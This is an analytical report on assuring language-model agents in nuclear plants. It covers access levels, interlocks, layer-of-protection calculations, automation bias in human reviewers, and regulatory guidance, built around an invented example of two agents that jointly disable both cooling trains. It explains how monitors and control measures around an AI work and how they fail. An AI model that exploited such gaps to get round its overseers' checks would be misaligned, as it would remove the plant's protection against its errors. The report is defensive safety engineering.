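Testing cannot show that a group of language-model agents is reliable enough for a safety function, but engineers can limit the damage that the agents' failures do. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, asks whether a plant can use AI safely even if the AI itself is not safe. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that this is possible, using a car as an example. Adaptive cruise control can rely on AI if a separate system, using radar and simple rules, avoids collisions when the AI is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, think no one can assure a system built around a language model without some external check. All three papers argue from engineering principles and report no plant data.

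### Inside and outside the control loop

Bye's answer depends on where the plant uses the AI. He defines the control loop as the functions that directly influence the plant's state in real time, including the human operators. Programs that regulate the level in a tank or help operators diagnose a fault are inside the loop. Maintenance planning and searches of operating experience are outside it, and their users are mostly engineers, who have time to check an answer before anyone acts on it. Bye notes that AI developers may be satisfied when 94 per cent of answers are correct, whereas nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million.

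Agents outside the loop can still cause harm. A maintenance mistake can leave a fault hidden until the plant needs the equipment. A tool can also become part of the loop without any change to its software, as in Bye's example of a search of operating experience that someone later connects to a system advising control room operators. An assessor therefore has to find out who uses an agent's output and how quickly that output affects the plant.

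### Five levels of access

A plant can restrict its agents to different degrees. The table starts with the tightest limit:

| Access | What an assessor must verify | How harm can still occur |
|---|---|---|
| No plant connection | No path leads back into the control network | People follow a document that contains an error |
| Read-only data | The agent's account cannot write, and every reading shows its age | The agent misreads the data or uses old values |
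| Advice to operators | Operators can see the evidence and can work without the agent | Operators follow wrong advice or trust the agent's silence |
| Actions that need approval | Nothing happens without a valid approval of that exact action | A person approves a harmful action |
| Actions inside engineered limits | The limits hold whatever the agent decides | The limits do not cover the hazard |

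For agents without a plant connection, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends sending data out of the control network so that the AI needs no lasting access to that network. CISA, the US cyber security agency, wrote this guidance with partners in six other countries. The guidance also warns that some control devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection. An assessor who checks only the systems that the plant calls "AI" could miss these devices.

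The database or gateway has to enforce read-only access, because an instruction in the agent's prompt does not remove its ability to write. Hildebrandt sets minimum requirements for each kind of tool. A query about the plant's state should identify the signal and warn when the reading is older than a set limit. A procedure search should give the revision and separate quotations from interpretation.

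Advice is harder to contain than commands, because a monitor can block a command to a valve but cannot undo an operator's mistaken belief. Winther and Fredriksen's approach therefore works less well for advice, and their analysis leaves out human–AI interaction. Bye considers it possible to use a language model to filter alarms during a disturbance. If the model dropped the alarm for low cooling flow, the operators would see no false statement to challenge. Keeping the full alarm list on display would give them a chance to notice the omission. CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in plants. But Hildebrandt expects people to start treating a useful agent as an authority outside its intended role, so assessors also need to check how staff use its advice in practice.

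Hildebrandt wants human authorisation, an audit trail and transaction boundaries for tools that can write. Transaction boundaries ensure that a group of changes takes effect completely or not at all. Approvals should also expire, because the other train may go out of service between an approval and the action.

An agent that acts without approval needs limits that do not depend on its judgement. Winther and Fredriksen keep the plant's existing controller alongside the AI and add a monitor that watches the plant's state. In every control cycle, the monitor selects whether the AI or the existing controller may act. If the plant also has an independent safety system, the assessor must verify that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with it.

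Without an independent safety system, the assessor must also verify that the monitor hands over control before the plant becomes unsafe, that the existing controller can recover from the state it inherits, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can cause that controller to fail. Whether the controller can recover in time depends on how fast the process changes. In a hypothetical example, a vessel becomes unsafe at 100°C, the monitor hands over at 90°C, and the existing controller takes three minutes to stop a rise. If the temperature climbs by 2°C a minute, it peaks at 96°C, but at 5°C a minute it reaches 105°C.

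Winther and Fredriksen argue that with an independent safety system, the AI's errors affect reliability more than safety, because they cause unnecessary shutdowns instead of accidents. This is too optimistic for a nuclear plant, where every shutdown creates a need for cooling. In the earlier invented example, one unexpected shutdown a year led to a loss of cooling about once in 10,000 years. Four more shutdowns a year caused by an AI controller would raise that to about once in 2,000 years, even if the AI never interfered with the safety system. Winther and Fredriksen's monitor would reduce the number of extra shutdowns, but a licence holder would have to show by how much.

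### Locks for the two cooling trains

An engineered limit suits the two-train hazard because a simple program can recognise the dangerous condition. The reservation program that removed the overlaps acts as a lock. Neither agent has to be reliable as long as no one can release a train without going through the program.

An interlock on the equipment can stop a technician who goes to train B after a telephone call, which a software lock can't do. For example, the isolation valves of both trains could need the same physical key to close, with the key trapped in a closed valve until someone reopens the valve. With only one key, technicians can isolate only one train at a time.

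The lock also brings new failures:

| Failure | Consequence | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An agent crashes while it holds train A | No one can test or repair train B | A named person inspects train A and clears the reservation |
| A reservation expires while the pump is still in pieces | The lock also releases train B | Equipment readings, not a timer, end the reservation |
| The lock restarts with an empty memory | It releases a train while the other is out | It refuses every request until it has read the state of both trains |
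| A network fault separates the lock from its backup copy | Each copy releases a different train | Only one copy may grant requests |
| Train B has a hidden fault | The lock releases train A and leaves no working train | Staff test train B before they release train A |

Under several of these remedies, the lock denies requests in uncertain cases. This prevents overlaps but can delay repairs, and frequent denials tempt staff to bypass the lock. Adding a second lock can cause a deadlock. If the maintenance agent holds train A and waits for the plant's only crane, while another agent holds the crane and waits for train A, neither can continue. Requiring every agent to request the train before the crane would prevent this.

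### Calculating the value of each layer

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a standard method in process plants for estimating how much such barriers reduce risk. It multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the probability that each independent layer fails to stop it. The analyst then compares the result with a target. Chambers (2020) explains in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* that the remaining gap determines how reliable an additional safety system must be.

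Suppose, with invented figures, that agents make one harmful request a year, which would take the last cooling train out of service. A person reviews every request and misses 10 per cent of the harmful ones. An interlock then blocks what the reviewer missed, but fails once in 1,000 demands. If the two layers are independent, a harmful request takes effect

1 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 times a year,

or once in 10,000 years. If reviewers miss 50 per cent, the result is 0.0005 a year, or once in 2,000 years. To return to 0.0001, the plant would need an interlock that fails only once in 5,000 demands.

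The frequency of harmful requests matters just as much. Under the weekly work order, the agents caused about 15 overlaps a year. If they made harmful requests that often, there would be 0.0015 harmful actions a year even with the better reviewers.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers do not fail for the same reason. Suppose the reviewer and the interlock both rely on the equipment record, and the record falsely lists the other train as available in a share *q* of harmful requests. Both layers then fail in all of those cases, and the annual frequency is

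*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.1 × 0.001.

If *q* is only 1 per cent, this comes to about 0.01, or 100 times the original result. In practice *q* could be much higher, because the agents use the same record and a false entry in it may have caused the harmful request. If false entries cause half the requests, the expected rate is one harmful action every two years, despite two layers that looked strong on paper. The beta factor summarises this kind of dependence for similar components.

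The remedy is to give the interlock its own source of information, such as valve positions and flow readings from the trains. When the record is false, the reviewer still misses the problem, but the interlock catches it in all but one of 1,000 cases. With *q* at one half, the frequency falls to

0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00055 a year,

or about once in 1,800 years.

Analysts have wrongly treated checks as independent in studies of real plants. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes problems that British regulators found in layer of protection analysis (LOPA) studies of fuel depots. The regulators had asked for the studies after an overfilled petrol tank led to an explosion at Buncefield in 2005. In one study, an operator read a tank gauge and a colleague confirmed the level by dipping the tank. The analyst gave each check an error probability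 of 0.001 and multiplied the two to get one in a million. But people who work together at one site are unlikely to err independently, and the 0.001 figure came from a generic table of unknown origin. The industry's guidance warned that a second check might add little or nothing.

Chambers and Pearson cite four requirements for a valid layer. It must address a specific hazard, be independent of the other layers, work dependably, and allow regular checks that it still works. They also count everything needed to stop the event as part of the layer, so a layer that relies on an alarm includes the operator's response and the valve that stops the flow. Likewise, a plant can claim credit for human review only if the reviewer has enough information and time to recognise a harmful request, and if a refusal stops the agent.

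### How much credit human approval deserves

The assumption that reviewers miss 10 per cent of bad requests follows common practice. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives 0.1 as the typical assumed probability that an operator fails to take the correct action in a well-designed system. But approving an agent's requests is different, because the reviewer has to notice the rare bad request among many good ones. People also tend to accept a machine's output and check it less, which is called automation bias.

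Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, collects evidence on this tendency, mainly from medicine:

| Participants and task | Help they received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians in 13 US states, randomised written cases | Accurate AI | Accuracy rose by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points |
| Clinicians in the same study | Systematically biased AI | Accuracy fell by 11.3 points |
| Clinicians in the same study | Biased AI with explanations | Accuracy fell by 9.1 points |
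| Clinicians assessing chest pain, randomised trial | GPT-4 | Accuracy rose from 47 to 65 per cent in one patient group and from 63 to 80 in another |
| Junior doctors reading electrocardiograms | Deliberately inaccurate system | Accuracy fell from 57 to 48 per cent |
| Clinicians in several controlled studies | Automated guidance | They changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11 per cent of cases |

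AI can therefore improve decisions and still mislead people when it is wrong. The explanations made no statistically significant difference to the harm from biased AI, so a plant should not rely on an agent's stated reasons to help a reviewer catch its errors.

None of these studies measured how often a plant supervisor would approve a harmful request. The range of 6 to 11 per cent does not isolate the cases where the guidance was wrong, so it is not good support for the usual 10 per cent. If the guidance was wrong in a fifth of cases and caused all the harmful changes, a rate of 8 per cent across all cases would mean 40 per cent of the cases with wrong guidance. The junior doctors were wrong 52 per cent of the time with misleading help, but they were already wrong 43 per cent of the time without it. A supervisor with a clear procedure and independent instruments might do much better. Still,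 the evidence makes it sensible to include in the safety calculation a case where the supervisor approves half of the harmful requests.

Simulated flights resemble plant operation more closely. Stein reports experiments in which pilots followed incorrect automated recommendations that conflicted with other evidence. Some shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, after saying beforehand that they would not. In related experiments, teams responded no better than individuals to problems that the automation failed to flag. A second approver may therefore add less protection than the LOPA multiplication suggests.

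Automation bias can also grow as the agents improve, because reviewers who rarely find an error learn to check less. Suppose an upgrade halves the number of harmful requests to 0.5 a year, but reviewers then miss 50 per cent of them instead of 10. Harmful actions rise from 0.0001 to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.00025 a year, so the plant is less safe after the upgrade.

Stein cites evidence that people make fewer such errors when they feel personally accountable, and that training pilots with deliberate automation failures works better than only warning them. CISA suggests teaching staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses, which would also reduce the reliance on shared data. Bye proposes randomly mixing good and bad advice to keep operators alert, though he calls this a wild idea. It would be safer in a simulator than in a working plant, where an operator might follow the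 bad advice.

Stein's paper is about people who review safety documents, and Stein acknowledges that direct nuclear evidence is scarce. These reviewers have more time than operators, but they can still get used to reliable output or assume that a colleague has checked it.

### Adjusting guidance to the operator

A reviewer's reliability also varies during a shift. In *NuHF-Claw*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) propose adjusting an AI system's freedom to the operator's estimated workload and risk of error. One agent links each procedure step to the buttons and displays the operator will need. Another simulates how the operator perceives, remembers and acts, to predict delays and confusion. A third uses a language model to estimate the probability of human error from the working conditions. A "safety gate" combines these estimates. When the risk is low, it may allow minor help with finding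 the right screen. When the risk is high, it restricts the system to suggestions with an explanation and requires the operator's approval.

The gate prevents the AI from taking over when the operator is struggling, but it also relies on human approval when the operator is least able to check a suggestion. A high workload could instead be a reason to postpone the action, call a colleague or rely on an interlock. Another problem is that the error estimate can take up to 150 seconds in a complex scenario. Xiao and colleagues list faster processing as future work.

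They tested the design on a full-scope simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor, using procedures for a reactor shutdown test. They report recruiting three graduate students, who each spent 20 to 40 minutes and together produced about three hours of data, but three people could have produced at most two hours in that time. A later passage mentions six participants, which would fit the total better.

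The system predicted a workload score of 55.83 for the busiest of three operator roles, compared with 33.33 and 36.67 for the other two. Xiao and colleagues report that its predictions agreed with questionnaires and that its predicted task times matched recordings of cursor movements. This supports the workload model, though only for a few students and one set of procedures. The researchers did not compare operators with and without the gate or report whether it stopped harmful suggestions. The validation therefore does not justify claiming a lower miss rate for human approval in a LOPA calculation.

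### What tight limits cost

Limits can also prevent actions that would have made the plant safer. Winther and Fredriksen point out that a monitor that checks the AI's output will reject anything outside its rules, even if the AI has found a better response than the conventional controller would find. They see an advantage in a monitor that tracks the plant's state and intervenes only when the plant approaches a limit. This gives the AI more freedom but leaves less time to recover from its mistakes.

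A hypothetical example shows how much a plant might give up. A pump in train B develops a hidden fault once a year, and routine tests find it after ten days. Train A is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, and the reactor shuts down unexpectedly once a year. These faults would therefore cause the plant to lose cooling about 10/365 × 0.01 = 0.00027 times a year, or 270 times in a million years.

Suppose an agent with live data recognises early signs of the fault. If it recommends a test and staff approve it, they find the fault after three days, and losses of cooling fall to about 80 in a million years. If the agent may start the test itself, it finds the fault after two days, and losses fall to about 55. Requiring approval would keep almost nine-tenths of the benefit, whereas giving the agent no live data would forgo all of it. Letting the agent act alone would be worthwhile only if doing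 so added fewer than about 27 losses of cooling in a million years, including any caused by tests started at the wrong time.

How much autonomy is acceptable also depends on how bad an accident could be. Bye thinks full autonomy might be acceptable for a nuclear battery in a satellite or a plant deep underground in a remote place, but expects ordinary plants to keep human oversight.

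## What regulators ask for and how the safety case is built

Engineers can find the overlap between the two agents, estimate how often it happens and put a lock on both trains, but the licence holder still has to show a regulator that this is enough. Regulators will judge the evidence mostly by laws and guidance that predate AI agents. Much of the recent writing about AI in nuclear plants is neither law nor guidance.

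### What three regulators agree on

In a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), ONR and the NRC sort AI systems by the consequences of failure and the degree of autonomy:

| | People can check the output before anyone acts on it | The AI acts with little or no human intervention |
|---|---|---|
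| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Most freedom to deploy | Less time to respond to faults, so the model needs more upkeep |
| Failure could significantly affect safety | Every output needs robust checking | The AI must work, or a more robust system must cover for it |

The regulators warn that a system can look harmless on this grid and still add risk. In their example, an AI system recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine then trips more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the reactor's safety systems have to work more often than their designers intended.

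Placing agents on the grid one at a time can also mislead an assessor. If the maintenance agent wrongly releases train A while train B is in service, the plant can still cool its fuel, so the agent might seem to belong in the top row. The same is true of the test agent. Together, they can remove both trains from service, which puts the pair in the bottom row. The joint paper does not discuss groups of agents, so an assessor would have to decide to classify them together.

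The regulators recommend clear boundaries around the AI, continuous monitoring, and conventional systems that restrict its inputs and outputs. They note that AI may complicate a system needlessly, and they prefer the simplest technology that can do the job because, they say, no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and testing alone cannot give significant assurance of most AI systems. Confidence therefore has to come largely from the equipment around the AI.

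They also favour dividing AI into modules, so that engineers can trace an error to one module and keep it from affecting the rest. This works for a model that misreads a gauge, but it would not help with the overlapping releases, where no module made an error and the hazard came from dividing the work between two agents.

Much of the paper concerns how people will work with the AI. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional control circuit and notice when it malfunctions, but they cannot do this with a neural network. CNSC, ONR and the NRC therefore want designers to decide how staff will monitor the AI, how to recognise when a person should intervene, and when control can return to the AI. They add that when a plant automates a task, someone usually has the new task of supervising the machine, and the plant has to allow for that in training and staffing.

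The three regulators state that their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. One regulator's decision does not bind the others, so a system accepted in one country may be assessed again in another.

### The British duty to reduce risk

British law mostly sets goals and leaves the method to the licence holder. The central duty is to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means taking every further safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

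The two-train plant shows how the duty works, again with invented figures. Under the weekly work order, the agents cause 15 overlaps a year. If each lasts four hours, the plant has no cooling train in service for 60 hours a year, or 0.7 per cent of the time. With one unexpected shutdown a year, it would lose cooling about once every 146 years. If such an accident cost £10 billion, the expected cost would be almost £70 million a year, and the licence holder would have to buy a £500,000 reservation program.

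Suppose the program cuts the risk to one accident in 100,000 years, and a physical interlock would cut it further to one in a million years. The interlock would save an expected £90,000 a year, or £1.8 million over 20 years, but would cost £3 million. An ordinary business would not install it, but the licence holder would probably have to, because £3 million is not grossly more than £1.8 million. The law sets no fixed multiple, but if a regulator regarded ten times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, the duty would extend to measures costing up to £18 million.

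All of this depends on someone having found the 15 overlaps. A licence holder that reviewed each agent separately would calculate no risk from overlaps and see no reason to spend anything.

The duty also covers the choice of technology. ONR expects the licence holder to compare the AI with its alternatives over the system's whole life, though it acknowledges that there is often little real-world data for this comparison. The licence holder would therefore have to explain why two agents should release the trains rather than a planner with a calendar, who could also do it.

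Inspectors usually judge whether a measure is reasonably practicable by looking at good practice elsewhere. For AI in nuclear plants, ONR describes good practice as still emerging and not yet proven by extensive use. A licence holder therefore cannot simply point to what other plants do, as it could for a pump.

### Two uses in a regulatory sandbox

ONR examined how far the existing rules would apply to AI in a regulatory sandbox, where regulators and companies discuss a proposed use before anyone applies for permission. The project ran for seven months to March 2026. Besides the inspection of weld images, it covered two nuclear waste tasks. In one, a camera films drops of radioactive sludge, and the AI estimates from their shape how runny the sludge is and advises an operator how far to fill a container. In the other, the AI picks out particular items from mixed waste, and a conventional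 gamma detector checks their radioactivity.

The participants organised their discussions around mock safety cases with three claims: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them at the start, and it will continue to meet them. The two cooling agents would have failed the first claim, because their requirements allowed them to rely on a late equipment record.

ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed systems would be incompatible with the existing rules. But all of these systems used supervised machine learning, which trains a model on labelled examples, and none involved interacting agents. ONR notes that a person can check the results of single-task models like these more easily than those of a general-purpose generative model.

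The weld system does, however, chain two AI components: the first finds defects, and the second classifies them as acceptable or unacceptable. Suppose each meets the 90 per cent detection target and their errors are independent. The first passes on 90 per cent of the unacceptable defects and the second correctly classifies 90 per cent of those, so together they catch only 81 per cent. Both would need to reach about 95 per cent for the whole system to meet the target, so even a one-way chain needs a requirement on the whole system, not just on each component.

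The waste-sorting proposal shows why a safety case must specify what each safeguard covers. The AI currently detects about 80 per cent of the items it should find, whereas the manual process sends no items to the wrong place. A gamma detector that checked only the items the AI picked out would reveal the AI's false alarms but not the items it missed.

### Justifying the system around the AI

ONR also commissioned two reports from Adelard, a British safety consultancy, and published them on its *Artificial intelligence (AI)* web page. The reports are research and create no obligations.

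Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) explains why the usual British approach to safety software works poorly for AI. The first leg of that approach, production excellence, shows that the developers followed good practice at every stage, from the specification to the finished system. The second leg consists of independent checks. Machine learning weakens the first leg because engineers cannot trace a requirement to the part of the model that fulfils it. The independent checks have to rely on testing, which cannot cover every possible input, and the system's behaviour can change abruptly between two similar inputs.

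Adelard therefore recommends justifying the whole system of people, software and equipment in which the AI works, and describes three arguments that a licence holder could make:

- The plant can tolerate any failure of the AI.
- The AI could cause a hazard, but other equipment or people will prevent it.
- The AI could cause a hazard, but it reduces larger risks by more than it adds.

Different hazards in the same plant may need different safety arguments. The most robust argument is that the AI can only choose among safe settings, so the plant stays safe whatever it chooses. But this argument is easy to misuse. Adelard points out that it would also hold for a random number generator, so a licence holder would still have to show that the AI is worth having.

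The second argument needs monitors, and Adelard distinguishes three kinds. The first checks whether the AI's inputs resemble those it was designed for. The second examines the AI's internal state for signs of uncertainty, although its confidence scores should not be treated as probabilities. The third checks the outputs against fixed limits, and Adelard's examples include interlocks on cooling-system valves. Only an output monitor would help with the two trains, because both agents received normal-looking inputs and had good reason to be confident.

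Adelard grades autonomy in four levels: information, advice, limited control and full autonomy. Limited control covers simple actions such as moving one actuator, while full autonomy involves planned sequences of actions that affect several interdependent systems. The maintenance agent, which can only release train A, and the test agent might each qualify for limited control. But their trains depend on each other, so together the agents can affect the plant in ways that neither grade reflects. Adelard expects full autonomy to be justifiable only where safety is not at stake or where external constraints make every possible behaviour safe.

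Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) also bases its risk rating on whether anyone would notice a failure. For a safety-critical function, the risk is medium if monitors or staff can detect the AI's failures, and high if the failures are plausible enough to go unnoticed. The overlap would be hard to notice, because each agent's reasoning looks correct and the record shows both trains as available.

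The route map has three phases: research over one to two years, a first response to deployment problems over one to five, and a mature approach over three to ten. Adelard judges that the nuclear industry is still early in the first phase, and expects "critical and co-operative systems" to become justifiable only in the third. Its example is AI in control rooms, so "co-operative" may mean working with operators as much as agents working together. Either way, a licence holder that proposed a group of agents for a safety function today would be years ahead of this schedule.

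### The United States, Canada and international rules

The NRC assesses plants under detailed federal regulations and extensive guidance. One guidance document, BTP 7-19, mentions unintended interactions and emergent behaviour, which comes close to describing coordination failures. In 2024 Southwest Research Institute carried out a gap assessment for the agency to find regulatory guides that do not fit AI, for example because they assume a person will perform an action. The NRC's AI strategic plan covers fiscal years 2023 to 2027 and is in its last year. The agency's website now uses "SI" for AI, so a search for newer documents needs to include both terms.

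In Canada, too, applicants begin with general rules. The annex to the regulators' joint paper lists CNSC's document on reactor design and a Canadian standard on cyber security among the texts that could apply to an AI system. CNSC, ONR and the NRC suggest that applicants identify the most suitable existing standards, find where they do not fit the AI, and propose measures to cover the gaps.

The International Atomic Energy Agency advises its member states but does not license plants. ONR describes its publication on AI in the nuclear power industry as a broad introduction. In April 2026, ONR reported that a further document on safety and security was in preparation.

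The European Union's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in managing or operating certain critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply. An agent that releases cooling trains could well fall into this category, while one that only searches old reports probably would not. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. The company that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it. These duties were due to begin for critical infrastructure in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported that month.

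The Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise when they interact with people or other systems, and their documentation must describe interactions with other AI systems where relevant. But these duties apply to the provider of each system. If one company supplied the maintenance agent and another the test agent, both could document their products thoroughly without either knowing about the weekly work order.

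Chemical and other process plants rely heavily on two international standards. IEC 61508 covers the safety of electronic and programmable systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to the process industries. Both divide safety functions into safety integrity levels according to how rarely they must fail. A level 2 function, for example, may fail between once in 100 and once in 1,000 demands. A simple interlock can meet such a target, but an agent without a credible failure probability cannot. IEC 61511 credits an ordinary control system outside the safety system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, so the same limit would apply to an agent in that position.

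These documents differ in force:

| Kind of document | Examples | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| Law | ALARP duty, US federal regulations, EU AI Act | Binding on those it covers |
| Regulators' guidance | BTP 7-19, CNSC's document on reactor design | Shows how the regulator will judge an application; can become binding through a licence |
| Technical standards | IEC 61508, IEC 61511 | Binding if a law, licence or contract adopts them |
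| Discussion papers and research | The three regulators' paper, the sandbox report, the Adelard reports | Nothing |

The joint paper, the sandbox and Adelard's route map set no specific requirements for interacting agents, so a licence holder has to build its safety case from general duties.

### A safety case for the two cooling trains

Suppose the invented plant has adopted the reservation program, and a physical key interlock backs it up. The licence holder's main claim is that the plant always keeps at least one cooling train in service, whatever the maintenance and test agents do. The claim applies to these two agents, with their present tools and work schedule. Five further claims support it:

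| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **Interactions identified:** the analysis covers every way the agents could disable both trains | A hazard analysis by operators, technicians and the agents' suppliers, compared with published lists of agent failures | The analysts may not know about an informal practice, such as closing valves after a telephone call |
| **Joint failure bounded:** the agents disable both trains less than once in 10,000 years | A calculation that assumes the agents always fail together, and test records for the program and interlock | One maintenance error could disable both the program and the interlock |
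| **Whole system tested:** one train can always deliver 100 litres a second | 300 simulator runs without a failure, including runs with late data and crashed agents | The runs support a failure rate below one in 100 at best, and real work may differ from the scenarios |
| **Consequences limited:** if both trains are out, staff restore one before the fuel overheats | A flow alarm that does not use the equipment record, and timed drills | A crew in a drill expects trouble, and a dismantled pump takes longer to restore |
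| **Changes controlled:** nobody changes a model, prompt, tool or schedule without a review | Fixed software versions, a contract with each supplier, and daily reference cases | A planner may not realise that a new work order counts as a change |

The second claim requires no estimate of the agents' reliability. The plant issues 50 weekly work orders a year, and the calculation assumes that every one leads to a harmful request. If the reservation program misses one in 1,000 and the interlock independently misses one in 1,000 of those, both trains go out of service

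50 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.00005 times a year,

or once in 20,000 years. Better agents would improve the figure, but the case does not rely on them. This is Adelard's second argument, in which other equipment prevents the hazard.

The 300 test runs alone would be far too few to support a claim of once in 10,000 years. They check whether the parts work together as the calculation assumes. If a test showed the program granting two reservations at once, the licence holder would have to withdraw the calculation, however good the components' separate records were.

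A reviewer also has to consider how the doubts combine. Suppose the main claim needs all five claims to hold, and the reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each. The chance that all five hold is then between 75 and 95 per cent. It is 75 per cent if no two claims would fail in the same circumstances, because the five doubts of 5 per cent add up to 25 per cent, and it is 95 per cent if all five would fail together.

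Several claims in this safety case would probably fail together. If the hazard analysts overlooked a technician who closes valves after a telephone call, the test team would have no scenario for that action and the calculation would leave it out. The evidence for all three claims would look sound but have the same omission. A second hazard analysis by people who had not seen the first would therefore be more useful than another 300 test runs.

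The licence holder also has to describe the limits of the safety case. If a third agent gained permission to close a valve on train B, the licence holder would need to re-examine the first claim before relying on the others.

### Methods for building the argument

Researchers at the University of York have published two methods that a licence holder could use. The first, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), is for building a safety case for one machine-learning component. Engineers start with the safety requirements that the wider system places on the component. They then justify the training data, the training process, the tests of the finished model and its installation in the system. ONR used AMLAS in the sandbox as an example from another industry.

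AMLAS would suit the model that inspects weld images, because its developers control the training data. It fits the cooling agents less well, because a plant that rents a language model usually cannot examine the training data, which the supplier did not choose with cooling trains in mind. Even a complete AMLAS case for each agent would depend on requirements from the wider system, and in the example those requirements were wrong.

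The second method, Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), starts earlier and covers more. Engineers first describe where the system will operate and which situations could be hazardous. They use these descriptions to define how it can operate safely, derive design requirements, and plan what should happen if it ends up outside its intended setting. They can then use AMLAS to produce the evidence for any machine-learning component in the system.

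SACE is the better starting point for the two trains if the engineers draw its boundary around both agents, the equipment record and the work order. If they applied it to each agent separately, they would be treating the other agent as part of the surroundings. They could then find the overlap only if they described those surroundings in enough detail to include an agent that acts on the same late record.

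### Whether the existing rules are enough

ONR concludes from the sandbox that Britain's goal-setting law can accommodate AI better than detailed rules, which take time to write and can lag behind the technology. This argument has some force for interacting agents. The ALARP duty applies to risks from any source, so it already covers a loss of cooling caused by two agents. A rule written in 2024 for chatbots would probably not have covered agents that call tools, and a rule that named particular testing methods might soon have required the wrong ones.

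The sandbox is limited evidence for this conclusion, though. It involved a few narrow systems, and nobody submitted a full safety case for assessment. The project's stated aim was to accelerate the use of AI, and ONR also has a duty to help the companies it regulates to grow.

The case for more specific requirements is that a goal such as ALARP works well when inspectors and licence holders broadly agree on what a competent engineer would do, but is harder to apply where good practice does not yet exist. Adelard finds current AI standards too immature to be a solid basis for assessment. Many organisations have published principles for AI, such as transparency and human oversight, but few explain in much detail how to apply them to an engineered system. Adelard wants the nuclear industry to agree on its own set of principles and to break each one down into claims and the evidence that would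 support them.

Without such detail, two licence holders could satisfy the same duty in very different ways. One might analyse its agents together, while the other might submit a thorough report on each agent without considering them in combination. An inspector could still reject the second case, but only after noticing that the combined analysis was missing.

The law already covers this problem, so the strongest reason for new requirements is that people may overlook it. Regulators could address this through guidance, without new legislation. They could ask for a list of every agent that can change a shared record or piece of equipment, an analysis of what those agents can do in combination, and notice before a supplier changes a model. None of these requests depends on a particular kind of AI, so they would not soon become outdated. A detailed legal standard for testing language models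 would be harder to defend while experts still disagree about what such tests can prove.

### Who can check the case

Applying any of these rules takes people who understand both the plant and the AI. ONR expects a licence holder to be an "intelligent customer", meaning that its own staff understand what they are buying well enough to judge whether it is safe. ONR acknowledges that the nuclear sector has few people with the necessary skills, and regulators need them too. An expert in language models may not realise that a repaired pump can still be disconnected, and a cooling engineer may not know that an agent's information stops updating while it writes.

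ONR also wants safety cases to consider how reliance on AI affects staff skills over the years. In the two-train plant, the case assumes that operators can restore a train without the agents. If the agents schedule all the work for a decade, that assumption needs new evidence, such as results from drills with operators who joined after the plant began using the agents.

Suppliers may refuse to reveal how they trained a model, or which companies' components it contains. The licence holder then has to obtain the evidence some other way or build a case that does not need it. A regulator might inspect confidential documents under restrictions. For the cooling trains, the reservation program is the simpler solution. The plant can own the program's code and show it to anyone, so secrecy about the model matters much less.

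Inspection capacity may be a tighter limit. Ten project partners in the sandbox spent seven months discussing a handful of narrow systems, and ONR says similar work would need dedicated funding. The British government's fund for such projects offered up to £3.6 million, shared among regulators in all sectors. If dozens of plants each proposed several agents and updated them a few times a year, inspectors could not examine every change in that depth. They would have to concentrate on agents that can affect safety functions and rely on the licence holders' own reviews for the rest.

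Generative AI could speed up the writing of licensing documents, but the AI Now Institute has criticised this use. The main objection is that engineers discover faults in a design while they work out and write down why it is safe. If a model writes the text, the plant may get a convincing document without anyone having done that thinking. Errors can also be harder to spot in a fluent draft than in an obviously unfinished one.

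Supporters reply that the AI only prepares a draft and that experts remain responsible for it. Adelard similarly lists help with safety documents among the possible early uses of AI, but warns that unchecked outputs could have a significant effect on safety. The supporters' argument is reasonable for routine material, such as descriptions of equipment that engineers can compare with drawings. If an expert took half an hour to check each page of the 208-page draft from the US Department of Energy's test, the review would take 104 hours, or about 13 working days, and the team would still finish sooner than if people had written the draft.

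The reply is weaker for the central argument of a safety case. A reviewer can check that every sentence in a draft about the two agents is true and still not notice that the draft never mentions the work order. To find that omission, someone has to analyse the plant independently of the draft, which is the work the draft was supposed to save.
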